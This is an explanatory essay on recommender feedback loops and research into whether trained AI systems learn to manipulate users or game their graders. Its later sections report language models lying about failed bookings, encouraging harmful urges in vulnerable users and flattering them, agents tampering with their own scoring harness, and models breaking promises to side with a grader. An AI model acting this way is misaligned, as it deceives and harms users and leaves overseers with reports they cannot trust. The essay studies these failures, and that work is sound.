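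An environment is *recoverable* if, after any finite series of mistakes, an agent that knows the environment can still reach the best long-run average reward. It is *value-stable* if recovery is also fast, meaning roughly that the reward lost to k bad steps grows more slowly than k. For any countable list of value-stable environments, one policy achieves the best long-run average in all of them. If the environments are only recoverable, a policy can come close to the best average again and again, but it may do much worse in between.

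An example shows why slow recovery is not enough. Action A always gives a reward of 1. Action B gives no reward in one environment. In others, it starts to give a reward of 2 once the agent has chosen A at least s times and chosen B more times in a row than it has chosen A in total. The agent doesn't know s, or whether B ever gives a reward.

After 1,000 rounds of A, testing B takes more than 1,000 rounds without reward and lowers the average reward to about a half. A failed test doesn't show that B never gives a reward, because s may be larger than 1,000. No policy does well in all of these environments, because an agent that keeps testing will have its average repeatedly fall to about a half in the environment where B never gives a reward, while an agent that stops may miss the reward of 2 that B gives in another.

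When some mistakes are permanent, Ryabko and Hutter can guarantee only the reward that is still achievable after the worst possible history. If a robot can destroy itself and receive no reward afterwards, that guarantee is zero. AIXI has the same problem. Meulemans and colleagues note that random exploration can make AIXI optimal in the long run but might also disable the agent. An agent that can no longer affect anything counts as optimal, because no other policy would do better from there. For a company, the permanent loss might be users who leave for good.

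### The objection from scale

An engineer could reasonably object that these results have little relevance to deployed systems. Nobody can run AIXI or its embedded successors. Ryabko and Hutter's theorem doesn't establish how long learning takes, and the worked examples with Newcomb's problem have one state and two actions. Demski and Garrabrant reply that such models are meant for understanding a phenomenon that also affects systems people can run.

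The reply works well for the counterexamples. Making a value-based learner larger does not remove the reason it takes both boxes, so anyone who relies on such a learner to find the best policy is assuming that nobody responds to the policy itself. Theorems that guarantee near-optimal long-run reward assume that the agent can recover from early mistakes. Bengio and colleagues' guarantee for their predictor is only as good as the hypotheses it starts from.

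The reply is weaker for the positive results, which assume that the true universe is among the agent's hypotheses. Meulemans and colleagues expect practical versions of their agent to violate this assumption, and they don't know whether its advantages would then fade gradually or disappear.

The counterexamples also don't show that ordinary methods fail badly whenever an assumption is slightly wrong. In Aryal and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, always taking both boxes is the best policy if the predictor is less than 55% accurate. Always taking both boxes earns 1 point less than always taking one box at 60% accuracy, and 9 points less with a perfect predictor. The loss from ignoring policy dependence therefore grows as others predict the system more accurately, and developers could try to measure that accuracy.

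## How much recommender systems change the people they learn from

The damage from ignoring an environment's response depends on how strong the response is. The best evidence of its strength comes from recommender systems, because platforms have ranked posts, videos and search results for years, and researchers have run experiments on several of these platforms.

A recommender can affect its own training data without changing anyone's tastes, since people can click only on what they see. It can also change people's tastes and opinions, or change what creators produce in order to rank well. All of these effects can look alike in a platform's logs, because in each case something the platform promoted becomes more popular. When the platform stops promoting it, clicks may return to their old pattern the same day if only what people saw had changed, but changes in tastes, opinions, or what creators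 produce may last longer.

### Clicks that reflect the ranking

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Bias and Debias in Recommender System*, describe the problem of biased logs by comparing two averages. Let f(u, i) be the recommender's prediction of how user u will react to item i, and r_ui the user's real reaction. Then

true error = average difference between f(u, i) and r_ui over all pairs of users and items,

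measured error = the same average over only the pairs in the log.

A bigger log of the same kind doesn't remove the difference between the two averages, because users mostly react to items the platform has shown them and are more likely to rate items they like. If the log were a random sample of all user-item pairs, the averages would agree once it was large enough.

Suppose a news site ranks two articles. In the top position, 30% of readers would click on article A and 36% would click on article B. The lower position reduces clicks on either article by 42%. If A starts at the top, the log shows a click rate of 30% for A and 21% for B, so a site that ranks by click rate leaves A there. If B starts at the top, the log shows 36% for B and 17% for A, so B stays there. Each ranking produces clicks that support it, even though readers' tastes are the same. Retraining is proven to converge to a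 single stable model when the model's influence is weak, but that theorem doesn't apply here because clicks jump when the articles swap places instead of changing gradually with the model.

The site can easily solve this problem by swapping the positions of A and B for a small random group of readers and comparing the two articles' click rates in the same position. A few hundred readers who see B at the top would usually be enough. Chen and colleagues also list random data as a way to break the loop.

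### Performative power

The 42% in this example comes from an experiment on Google Search, which was designed to estimate a quantity that Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, had defined. Performative power measures how far a platform can move its users by changing its algorithm:

P = largest value, over the platform's possible actions f, of the average over users u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

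Here z(u) describes user u under the present algorithm, z_f(u) describes the same user if the platform took action f, and dist is the distance between the two. The investigator chooses what z contains. For example, z might be the number of minutes a week that someone spends watching radical videos. If adjusting the ranking in one way would change half the users' viewing time by ten minutes a week and not affect the rest, P is at least five minutes. It could be higher, because another adjustment might have a larger effect.

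The measure also limits what a platform can gain by steering. If L is the largest rate at which the loss can change with the data, then

loss of a model fitted to past data ≤ loss of the optimal model + 4·L·P.

When P is close to zero, a platform can do almost as well by fitting the data it has as by trying to change its users. Hardt and colleagues compare such a platform to a firm that is too small to influence the market price.

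Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, estimated a lower bound on search engines' power to change what people click. More than 80 people installed a browser extension that randomly rearranged the results of their everyday searches. Over five months, the researchers collected about 57,000 queries. Moving Google's top result down one place reduced its clicks by 42% on average, and moving it down two places reduced them by more than half. When the extension also added advertisements or shopping boxes, the reduction reached 66%. The effect on Bing was larger, but less certain because participants made few searches there.

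If people click on the top result in, say, 40% of searches, a 42% reduction means the platform can redirect at least 17 clicks per 100 searches by moving that result down one place. This is a large effect on behaviour, but the extension chose a new arrangement for every search, so the experiment doesn't show whether anyone's tastes changed or whether any effect would have outlasted the search.

### Models in which tastes change

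Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, model a user whose tastes move towards things they like and away from things they dislike. The user's tastes p and an item q are both arrows of length 1 in a space whose dimensions might be film genres. How much the user likes the item is p·q, the cosine of the angle between the arrows, which runs from −1 to 1. After the user sees the item, their tastes become

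p + η(p·q)q, rescaled to length 1,

where η is how easily the user changes.

This rule multiplies the part of p that points along q by 1 + η and leaves the part at right angles to q alone. Each viewing therefore divides the tangent of the angle by 1 + η. After t viewings of the same item,

tan(angle) = tan(initial angle)/(1 + η)^t.

Suppose η is 0.1 and the angle starts at 80°, so the user likes the item only slightly (0.17). After 20 viewings the angle is 40° and the liking is 0.76, and after 50 the liking is above 0.99. A user who starts at 100°, with a slight dislike, comes to dislike the item as strongly as the first user likes it.

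In this model, a recommender can get excellent ratings by finding anything the user mildly likes and showing it repeatedly, so high ratings are weak evidence that it found what the user originally wanted. Dean and Morgenstern therefore also look for recommendations that leave tastes roughly where they started. For example, two items at equal angles on either side of the user's tastes pull in opposite directions, so showing both about equally often roughly cancels their effects. To do this, the platform needs a varied enough set of items and must know the user's initial tastes, which are hard to learn because every recommendation made to learn them also changes them.

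*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models a user's interest in an item as a number, μ, that can grow without limit. In the paper's simulation, the user clicks on the item with probability 1/(1 + e^(−μ)). If a click raises μ by a small amount and a failure to click lowers it by the same amount, interest has no tendency to rise or fall at μ = 0, where the user clicks half the time. At μ = 1 the user clicks 73% of the time, so interest tends to rise, which makes clicks more likely still. Below zero, interest tends to fall and clicks become even less likely. Jiang and colleagues prove that under conditions like these, interest in any item the system keeps showing eventually goes to one extreme or the other.

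In a simulation, five recommenders each showed the user five items at a time. With four of them, both the recommendations and the user's strongest interests quickly narrowed to the five items that reinforced themselves most. The fifth, which recommended items at random, avoided this narrowing, but even random recommendations push interests to extremes in the long run. Trying out more items at random doesn't reliably help, because it can lead the recommender to the most strongly reinforcing items sooner. A steady supply of new items can prevent the problem, because the platform can then limit how often it shows each one.

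Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, studied a recommender that assumes users' tastes are fixed, although they shift toward what it recommends. It still learned what users liked under some conditions, but in others it polarised them, particularly if it experimented less and showed more of what had already worked. The two papers' findings therefore differ on whether experimenting helps, which depends on how people respond to recommendations.

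These models assume both the drift and its direction. People also get bored, and a model in which each viewing reduced interest could produce the opposite result. Researchers can use the models to work out which responses would be dangerous, but they need data from people to learn which responses are common.

### Simulated users and long-term engagement

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, studied recommenders that can plan for such changes. The simulated users gradually adapted their tastes to what they expected to see. Users with certain tastes also chose less randomly, which made them easier to engage. The researchers compared a *myopic* recommender, trained to maximise immediate engagement, with one trained by reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over ten steps.

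The long-term recommender moved most users towards a single region of tastes where they were easier to engage. The myopic recommender, which had a shorter planning horizon, moved them the same way but less strongly.

To penalise such shifts, Carroll and colleagues judge each chosen item by three sets of tastes and train the recommender to maximise

r(u_t) + ν₁·r(u_0) + ν₂·r(u_t^random).

Here r(u_t) is the item's value to the user now, r(u_0) is its value according to the user's initial tastes, and r(u_t^random) is its value according to the tastes the user would have developed with random recommendations. The weights ν₁ and ν₂ were both 1 in the experiments. A recommender that makes its users enjoy something they would otherwise have disliked scores well on the first term and badly on the other two.

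| Recommender | Value by tastes at the time | Value by initial tastes | Value by tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender had the highest engagement, but users got nothing of value from it, judged by their initial tastes. The penalty fixed this but reduced that engagement by 30%. Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight, though a company that sells advertising might consider it significant.

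A real platform can't observe tastes directly, so the researchers also trained a model to infer them from records of what users saw and chose. They used this model in place of the simulated users to train and evaluate recommenders. The model correctly ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one, but its estimate of harm was less reliable. It put the unpenalised recommender's total score at 7.17, when the true total was 3.36.

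Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which long-term training would improve the recommender's performance by changing users, and they say that not all real settings will be like this. Like the results from the simulated news site in the section on incentives, theirs show what a recommender could do if people responded as assumed.

### Experiments on real feeds

Field experiments have found much smaller effects. For *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the usual algorithmic one for three months during the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but the researchers detected no change in their polarisation or political attitudes. They also found that the chronological feed showed people more political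 and untrustworthy content on both platforms, and less uncivil content on Facebook. Some of these changes may have offset one another.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) suggest another explanation, that switching an algorithm off doesn't undo its earlier effects. In the summer of 2023, they paid active US users of X to spend seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed, either algorithmic or chronological. About three quarters of the 4,965 people who completed the study had used the algorithmic feed before.

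Among the roughly 1,200 people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved an index of political views 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, enough to move someone from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile. For example, 25% of those who switched called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who didn't. Among the roughly 3,800 who had started on the algorithmic feed, switching it off had no detectable effect on these views. Neither change affected party loyalty or hostility between the parties.

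The difference probably arose because the algorithm changed whom people followed. After seven weeks, 11.7% of those who had switched it on followed conservative accounts, compared with 8.0% of those who had stayed on the chronological feed. As a result, even their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts. Those who switched the algorithm off kept following the same kinds of accounts as before.

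This is the most direct evidence here of a recommender changing its own later data, because the accounts people follow strongly influence what X shows them next. It also means that a ranking's effect depends on earlier rankings, which the basic theory of retraining leaves out. But people who choose a chronological feed may respond differently from those who don't. Adjusting for age, education and similar characteristics didn't explain the difference, although the researchers couldn't adjust for traits such as a desire for control. The effects seemed to come mainly from Republicans and independents.

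Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues recruited 1,256 X users before the 2024 US election for a second experiment, which changed the ranking of particular posts (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025). A browser extension used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility towards the other party or antidemocratic attitudes. After three days without changes, it moved such posts down the feed for some users and added more of them for others. A week later, the first group felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than its control group, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the second felt 2.5 degrees colder than its own control group. Piccardi and colleagues equate each change to about three years of the national trend in polarisation, but the estimates are imprecise, and the 95% confidence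 interval for the 2.1-degree change runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees.

Users also reported more anger and sadness while scrolling through feeds with more hostile posts, but this difference had disappeared by the final survey. Changing the feeds had no significant effect on how long people used X or how often they liked and shared posts. A recommender's influence on people therefore doesn't always create a feedback loop. If someone's opinions change but their clicks don't, the change may not affect the data that the next model learns from.

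Evidence from other platforms is mixed. Gauthier and colleagues cite studies of YouTube and Google Search that found little evidence of *filter bubbles*, in which algorithms show people an increasingly narrow range of content. These findings mainly concern what people see, so they don't rule out changes in taste. They also cite a 2018 experiment in which people became less polarised after deactivating their Facebook accounts. But leaving Facebook removes the posts as well as the ranking, so the experiment doesn't show how much the ranking contributed.

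### Slow and population-wide effects

An effect measured over seven weeks could keep growing or level off. If every seven weeks on X added another 0.12 standard deviations, the shift would reach about 0.9 after a year. If each period added half as much as the one before, the total would never exceed 0.24. Gauthier and colleagues' data fit either pattern. Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that the effects are small by the usual conventions, but that people have used algorithmic feeds for years. The University of St.Gallen, where another of the researchers works, suggests that party loyalty may take much longer to change than opinions about current events.

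Longer experiments on individuals would still miss effects that appear only when a platform changes the ranking for everyone. Suppose a platform changes the ranking for 1% of its users. Their friends keep posting the same things, and creators have little reason to change their work for so small an audience. If the platform made the change for everyone, friends and creators might both respond, and the effect on the whole population could be larger or smaller than the experiment suggests. Hardt and colleagues face the same difficulty when they use experiments on individual viewers to estimate performative power, because they have to assume that what one viewer sees does not affect what another viewer does.

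The effect on creators is the least well measured. Hardt and colleagues describe how creators might adjust the length, type or description of their videos to rank higher, and they model a creator who does so whenever the benefit exceeds the cost. Suppose a high ranking is worth $100 a month to a creator who could earn $40 elsewhere. The platform can then get the creator to spend up to $60 on changes. In general,

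P ≤ 2·L·(value of a high ranking − value of the best alternative),

where L is now the largest change in content that a dollar can buy. The factor of 2 arises because the creator may have to undo changes made for the old algorithm before making new ones.

Competition reduces a platform's power over creators. In Hardt and colleagues' model, two platforms have no such power if creators regard them as perfect substitutes. Real platforms are seldom perfect substitutes, because a creator's audience may not follow them to another site. The model therefore suggests that dominant platforms have more influence over creators, but it doesn't measure how much content has changed.

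### An experiment on the whole loop

On present evidence, rankings have a large effect on clicks. On X in 2023, they also had a small effect on some political opinions and on whom people followed. The effect on follows, at least, seems to last after the ranking that caused it ends. None of the field experiments retrained a recommender on data from the people it had changed and then measured how the new version affected them, so they don't show the size of the feedback strength b for tastes, or whether it is near the level at which retraining stops converging.

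A platform could find out by randomising whole communities instead of individuals, for example separate language groups or countries, and dividing them into three groups for a year or more:

- The first group would get a chronological feed.
- The second would get a recommender that the platform regularly retrains on data from the first group only.
- The third would get a recommender that the platform retrains on the third group's own data.

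Comparing the first two groups would show how much a recommender changes people. Comparing the last two would show how much the feedback loop adds, because both recommenders would keep up with new content but only one would learn from people it had influenced. Each creator would have to work mainly for one community, so that their response to its ranking stayed there. The researchers would measure tastes with surveys and occasional random recommendations, since ordinary clicks would partly reflect the ranking. At the end, they could give all three groups the same feed and see whether the differences lasted.

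Such an experiment would need many more people than the existing ones because it would randomise whole communities. When individuals are randomised, about 1,600 people per group are enough to detect an effect of 0.1 standard deviations four times out of five. Members of a community resemble one another, so each additional member provides less new information. If 1% of the variation in opinions lies between communities, and each community has 10,000 members, the experiment would need about 16 communities in each of three groups, or nearly half a million people in all. A large platform has enough users, but it may not have 48 sufficiently separate communities, and it would have to keep some of them on a feed that people use less.

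## Whether trained systems use their influence without being told to

The experiments on real feeds show that a ranking can change people. Whether a system trained on people's responses will learn to use this influence is a separate question. Most of the evidence comes from language models, which developers train on user ratings and scores from automatic graders. Some models have learned to raise their ratings and scores by misleading users or interfering with the grading, although nobody told them to.

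The same behaviour can have different causes. Suppose a coding agent deletes a test that its program fails. It could have done so by accident, for example while tidying up old files. The deletion could be a learned habit, if deleting failing tests brought reward in training and the agent now does it without considering why. Or the agent could have worked out that its score depends on the tests and deleted this one to get more reward.

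These explanations predict different behaviour. An agent that is only tidying up will delete tests its program passes as readily as tests it fails. An agent that deletes tests out of habit will delete mainly failing ones, and will keep doing so for a while even after learning that the grader now penalises deletions. An agent that pursues reward will stop as soon as it learns this. The most informative experiments therefore change what a model believes about its grader while keeping its training history the same.

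### Ratings from simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Most of their experiments started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked with simulated users played by other language models. The researchers then updated the model to make well-rated answers more likely and badly rated ones less likely, and used the updated model in the next round.

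The experiments covered four situations. In one, a user asked the model to book a flight, but the booking tool failed, which the user couldn't see. The model learned to claim that it had booked the flight, or to talk the user out of the trip. In another, users seeking therapy described urges such as returning to drugs, and rated the model highly when it encouraged those urges. In conversations about politics, the model learned to agree strongly with users' views, however extreme.

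The remaining situation most closely resembles a recommender that changes its users. Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and those who tried it enjoyed it at first and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the risks, which raised its ratings by leading many more users to go ahead. Williams and colleagues describe this setting as unrealistic, but the original model behaved well in nearly all conversations, and the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

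In another version of the therapy test, only some users, the susceptible ones, rewarded the model for encouraging their harmful urges, and the rest rewarded sound advice. The model saw a short description of each user, and the descriptions of susceptible users hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful urges while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The result also held when the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

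Such a small minority can be enough because the model can treat the two groups differently. Suppose encouragement raises approval from 30% to 90% among the 2% of users who are susceptible, and lowers it from 80% to 10% among the rest. Overall approval would start at 79%, fall to 12% if the model encouraged everyone, and rise to 80.2% if it encouraged only the susceptible users. In the last case, a developer who watched the average would see a slight improvement.

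Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies, the first of which was to mix ordinary safety training into every round. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy test, even when safety examples made up as much as 75% of the data. But it improved the model's results on standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, so the model looked safer than it was. These tests were poor at detecting the problem anyway, since a model trained with 2% susceptible users did no worse on them than the original model.

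The second remedy used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some situations. In the booking test, filtering stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder for a judge to recognise as harmful. The researchers tried several versions of the filter, and none worked best in every situation.

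A learned habit is enough to explain all of this, because training rewarded the harmful answers directly and the model only had to learn which answers to give which users. When the researchers let a model write out its reasoning before it answered, it nearly always defended harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes while planning to manipulate that user. But written reasoning may not reflect what produced an answer, so it is weak evidence of a motive. Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows what training on ratings can produce if some people reward harmful answers, but not how many people do.

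### Flattery in GPT-4o

A version of this problem reached the public in April 2025 through an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, fuelled anger, validated doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

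Changes that are harmless separately can together reverse what training rewards. Suppose a frank answer scores 1 on the main signal and 0.5 with users, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.8. If user ratings make up 40% of the total reward, the frank answer scores higher, by 0.80 to 0.68. At 50% it still scores higher, by 0.75 to 0.70, but at 60% the flattering answer does, by 0.72 to 0.70. Starting from 40%, two changes that each add ten percentage points to the weight of user ratings would therefore pass if tested separately, but together they would make training favor the flattering answer.

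OpenAI's review did not catch the problem. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it because users in a small trial liked it. The trial tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and how much people used the model. OpenAI was therefore judging the model partly by the signal that training had just rewarded, and a model that had learned to please raters would do well on it. This is an example of the selection described in the section on incentives, where developers who compare versions by their results can end up rewarding influence over users.

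The simplest explanation for the model's flattery is a learned habit, since users' ratings rewarded flattery even though OpenAI did not want it. Nothing in the company's account suggests that the model was reasoning about its ratings. The update was live for only a few days, too short to show whether users who got used to flattery would have started to reward it more.

### From a racing boat to production training

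Researchers use *reward hacking* to mean any unintended behaviour that earns high reward, whether or not the agent changes the reward process. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known early case, in which an agent in a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, cites the boat as a clear case of hacking without pursuing reward, because the agent had no concept of what was scoring it.

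Language models can have such a concept. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024) tested whether a model that had learned milder forms of gaming, such as flattery, would go on to tamper with its own reward. The model sometimes did, but Williams and colleagues point out that tampering was very rare even with a carefully designed sequence of training tasks. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula et al., 2026) reviewed research on systems available up to mid-2025. It rated the evidence for reward hacking as "weakly plausible", its term for positive findings with important limitations, because the rates were low and nobody had confirmed that reward hacking emerged under natural conditions.

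Later evidence comes from training much closer to what companies use. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found that models which learned to hack their training tasks also behaved worse on unrelated prompts. Telling the model during training that the hack is acceptable, a method called *inoculation prompting*, partly prevented this. The models had evidently learned something broader than a narrow habit such as skipping difficult tests, because a narrow habit shouldn't spread to unrelated prompts or depend on whether the model had permission. What they learned need not have been a desire for reward.

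Agents now commonly hack some tasks without being told to. The evaluation organisation METR reported in June 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model it had tested with its standard agent software. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models ordinary instructions and found hacking in 30.5% of attempts at open-ended research tasks, but only 2.9% at narrower programming tasks.

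These rates don't establish a motive, because a model that hacks whenever it recognises a familiar opportunity could also produce them. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current models' misbehaviour as still somewhat incoherent, but increasingly like that of a system motivated to do well in training and evaluations.

### Agents that rewrite their own harness

Some agents have much more access to the process that scores them. The code around a language model, called its *harness*, gives the model tools, runs it on tasks, scores the results and keeps records. In a self-improving agent, the model proposes changes to this code, and the system keeps the versions that score best. A change can therefore raise the score by making the agent better at its tasks or by corrupting the measurement.

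In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) looked for such changes in the published records of four self-improving systems and one automated research system, ScientistOne. In their example, two lines in a large and mostly harmless update replace the measured accuracy with 100% before saving it. They also count edits that break rules about access, procedure or record-keeping as tampering.

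The language model GPT 5.6 Luna did the auditing. To measure its errors, the researchers had another model plant pairs of edits in real updates. Both edits in a pair were in the same place and had the same apparent purpose, but only one was tampering. Luna found 74.9% of the planted tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless edits.

That second figure is the error rate per edit, while the headline results count iterations, which can contain many edits. The last column of the table uses the published rates to estimate roughly how many harmless edits the average iteration would need for false alarms alone to explain the findings.

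| System | Iterations with at least one finding | Average findings per iteration | Harmless edits needed to explain them |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | 18 |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 15 |
| DGM | 63.1% | 1.18 | 19 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 5 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 3 |

False alarms could explain the result for AFlow, since three edits is not many. They are less likely to explain the results for the top three systems, unless those systems make very large updates. The auditor also misses about a quarter of real tampering, which makes the measured rates too low. If an average ADAS iteration contained five harmless edits, for example, correcting for both errors would leave about 1.1 tampering edits per iteration, almost the same as the raw figure. Ordinary edits may also cause fewer false alarms than the harmless edits in the test, which closely resembled tampering.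 The high rates are therefore probably not just noise, but the exact percentages are not very reliable.

The audit provides even less evidence about why the edits happened. Wang and colleagues deliberately ignored both the model's intent and whether an edit helped the agent's score. Nearly half of the 21 findings in AFlow concerned results credited to the wrong source or version, and these could easily be ordinary programming mistakes. In HyperAgents, 59% of the findings were in the code that evaluates the agent, where an error is more likely to raise the agent's score.

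Tampering can also spread without anyone intending it. The final best agents inherited an average of 5.2 findings from their ancestors in HyperAgents and 3.5 in DGM, and some of these dated from the first ten iterations of runs that lasted 80 to 100. Each new version inherits its parent's code, so a bad edit can survive because it inflates the score or because it arrived with a useful one. Researchers could separate these cases by undoing only the flagged edit and rescoring the agent with both its own scorer and an independent one. If only the agent's own scorer gave a lower score, the edit had been inflating the result.

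### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested more directly whether models pursue reward. They wrote thousands of synthetic articles, memos and other documents about what OpenAI's grader rewards and what someone else wants. In one set, for instance, the grader rewards one style of code and OpenAI's leadership prefers another. They trained one copy of a model on this set and another on a set with the preferences swapped. None of the documents showed a model acting on these preferences, so the copies had no example to imitate.

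The preferences have to conflict because a helpful model might otherwise assume that whatever the grader rewards is also what users want. Let R₁ be how often the model behaves in some way when the grader rewards it and the other party opposes it, and R₂ how often it does so when these preferences are swapped. The measure is

gap = ln[R₁/(1 − R₁)] − ln[R₂/(1 − R₂)].

A model with a fixed habit has a gap of about zero, because both copies share it. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

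The researchers applied this to four saved stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but couldn't finish its task without that tool. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leadership that wants honesty, or a grader that rewards honesty and leadership that wants the task finished.

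| Stage of training | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Changing the model's belief about what the grader rewards multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early stage and by about 68 at the late one. The late model was already breaking the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the belief that the grader rewards honesty caused the larger change. The copy with that belief would have looked fairly honest to a developer who tested only that copy. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, gave a similar pattern.

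Other tests used harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, models from later stages sided more with the grader against users, leadership and a fictional European law. When two of these other parties conflicted, how much the models favored one over the other changed comparatively little, so models from later stages were not simply better at absorbing whatever the documents said. The trend was clear in two of the four main tests and mixed in the others.

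A narrow habit doesn't explain these results well, because the two copies differ only in what they learned about other parties' wishes. The same method helps interpret reward hacking. Redwood Research had trained two models that learned to edit the files containing their tests. When the models chose between two coding styles, this training raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had learned more than how to edit tests.

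Højmark and colleagues cite related evidence from Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8. A monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of a grader changed the model's behaviour and reduced its reward in training, so the model must have been using that representation to earn reward at least some of the time.

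It is unclear how far these findings extend. The trend over training comes from one run, on mostly short tasks, and from intermediate versions that lacked the safety training companies normally add. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the trend with Olmo 3, an openly documented model, and found no effect. Olmo's training may not produce the tendency, or the method may not have worked on this model. Højmark and colleagues needed many adjustments to get reliable results and warn that a negative result on a new model is hard to interpret.

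A model that pursues reward also doesn't necessarily tamper. Meinke gives the example of a model that could write the expected test answers into its program but decides against it because a grader would probably notice. The model behaves as intended as long as it expects cheating to fail. Ordinary behavioural tests are therefore less informative, because they show what the model does under the grading it expects, and its expectations may change after deployment.

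### How training can spread a trait that nobody rewarded

The three explanations can also be stages of one process. A trait may first spread as a side effect, and later become useful enough for training to reinforce it directly. *The Price equation*, from evolutionary biology, describes how this works. Let z measure a trait in each of a model's outputs, let w be the factor by which training changes the probability of that output, and let w̄ be the average of w. Then

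change in the average trait = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E[w·Δz]/w̄.

The first term is selection, and is positive if outputs with the trait tend to gain probability. The second is the change in the trait itself, Δz, from one version of the model to the next. The equation applies even if the trait isn't what earned the reward.

Suppose that in 20% of its answers, a model mentions how its work will be scored, and that 60% of these answers are correct, compared with 50% of the others, perhaps because the model mentions scoring mainly when it is being careful. If training reweights answers in proportion to correctness, the share that mention scoring rises from 20% to 23% in one round. Each round multiplies the odds of a mention by 1.2, so if the difference in correctness stayed the same, the share would exceed 90% after 20 rounds.

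*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests the equation on features of a model's internal activity. The researchers rewarded the model only for correct answers to maths problems, and kept the features fixed so that only selection could act. Over 20 updates, features that had been more active in rewarded answers generally became more common, and those that had been less active became rarer. Reward can therefore amplify traits it isn't based on. Most of the change came in the first few updates.

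In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduce a framework for measuring the training pressures that make traits more common. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied training makes one such trait, the pursuit of reward, more likely to emerge.

A calculation shows how variety could have this effect. Suppose training lasts 100 rounds, and each round in which a strategy earns a reward multiplies its odds, relative to ordinary behaviour, by 1.2. A trick that works in only one environment starts with odds of 1 in 100, and thinking about the grader starts at 1 in a million. If all 100 rounds take place in that environment, both strategies grow equally fast and the trick stays 10,000 times as common. If the rounds are split equally among ten environments, each with its own trick, each trick grows for only ten rounds, by a factor of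 about 6. Thinking about the grader is rewarded in all ten environments, so it grows for all 100 rounds, by a factor of about 83 million, and ends up more than a thousand times as common as any of the tricks.

In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, enough variety likewise lets reward-seeking win even from a very low starting probability. Both calculations describe average outcomes. Reward-seeking can't spread if a model never happens to think about its grader during training. Turner raised this objection to the idea that agents will seek reward. The objection is weaker for modern language models than for an agent that learns from scratch, because language models have read a great deal about how developers train and grade them.

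Training a system in varied environments is also a standard way to prevent narrow habits, because a trick that fails in most environments brings little reward. But it may teach the system to pursue reward instead.

### Agents that acted on their own evaluations

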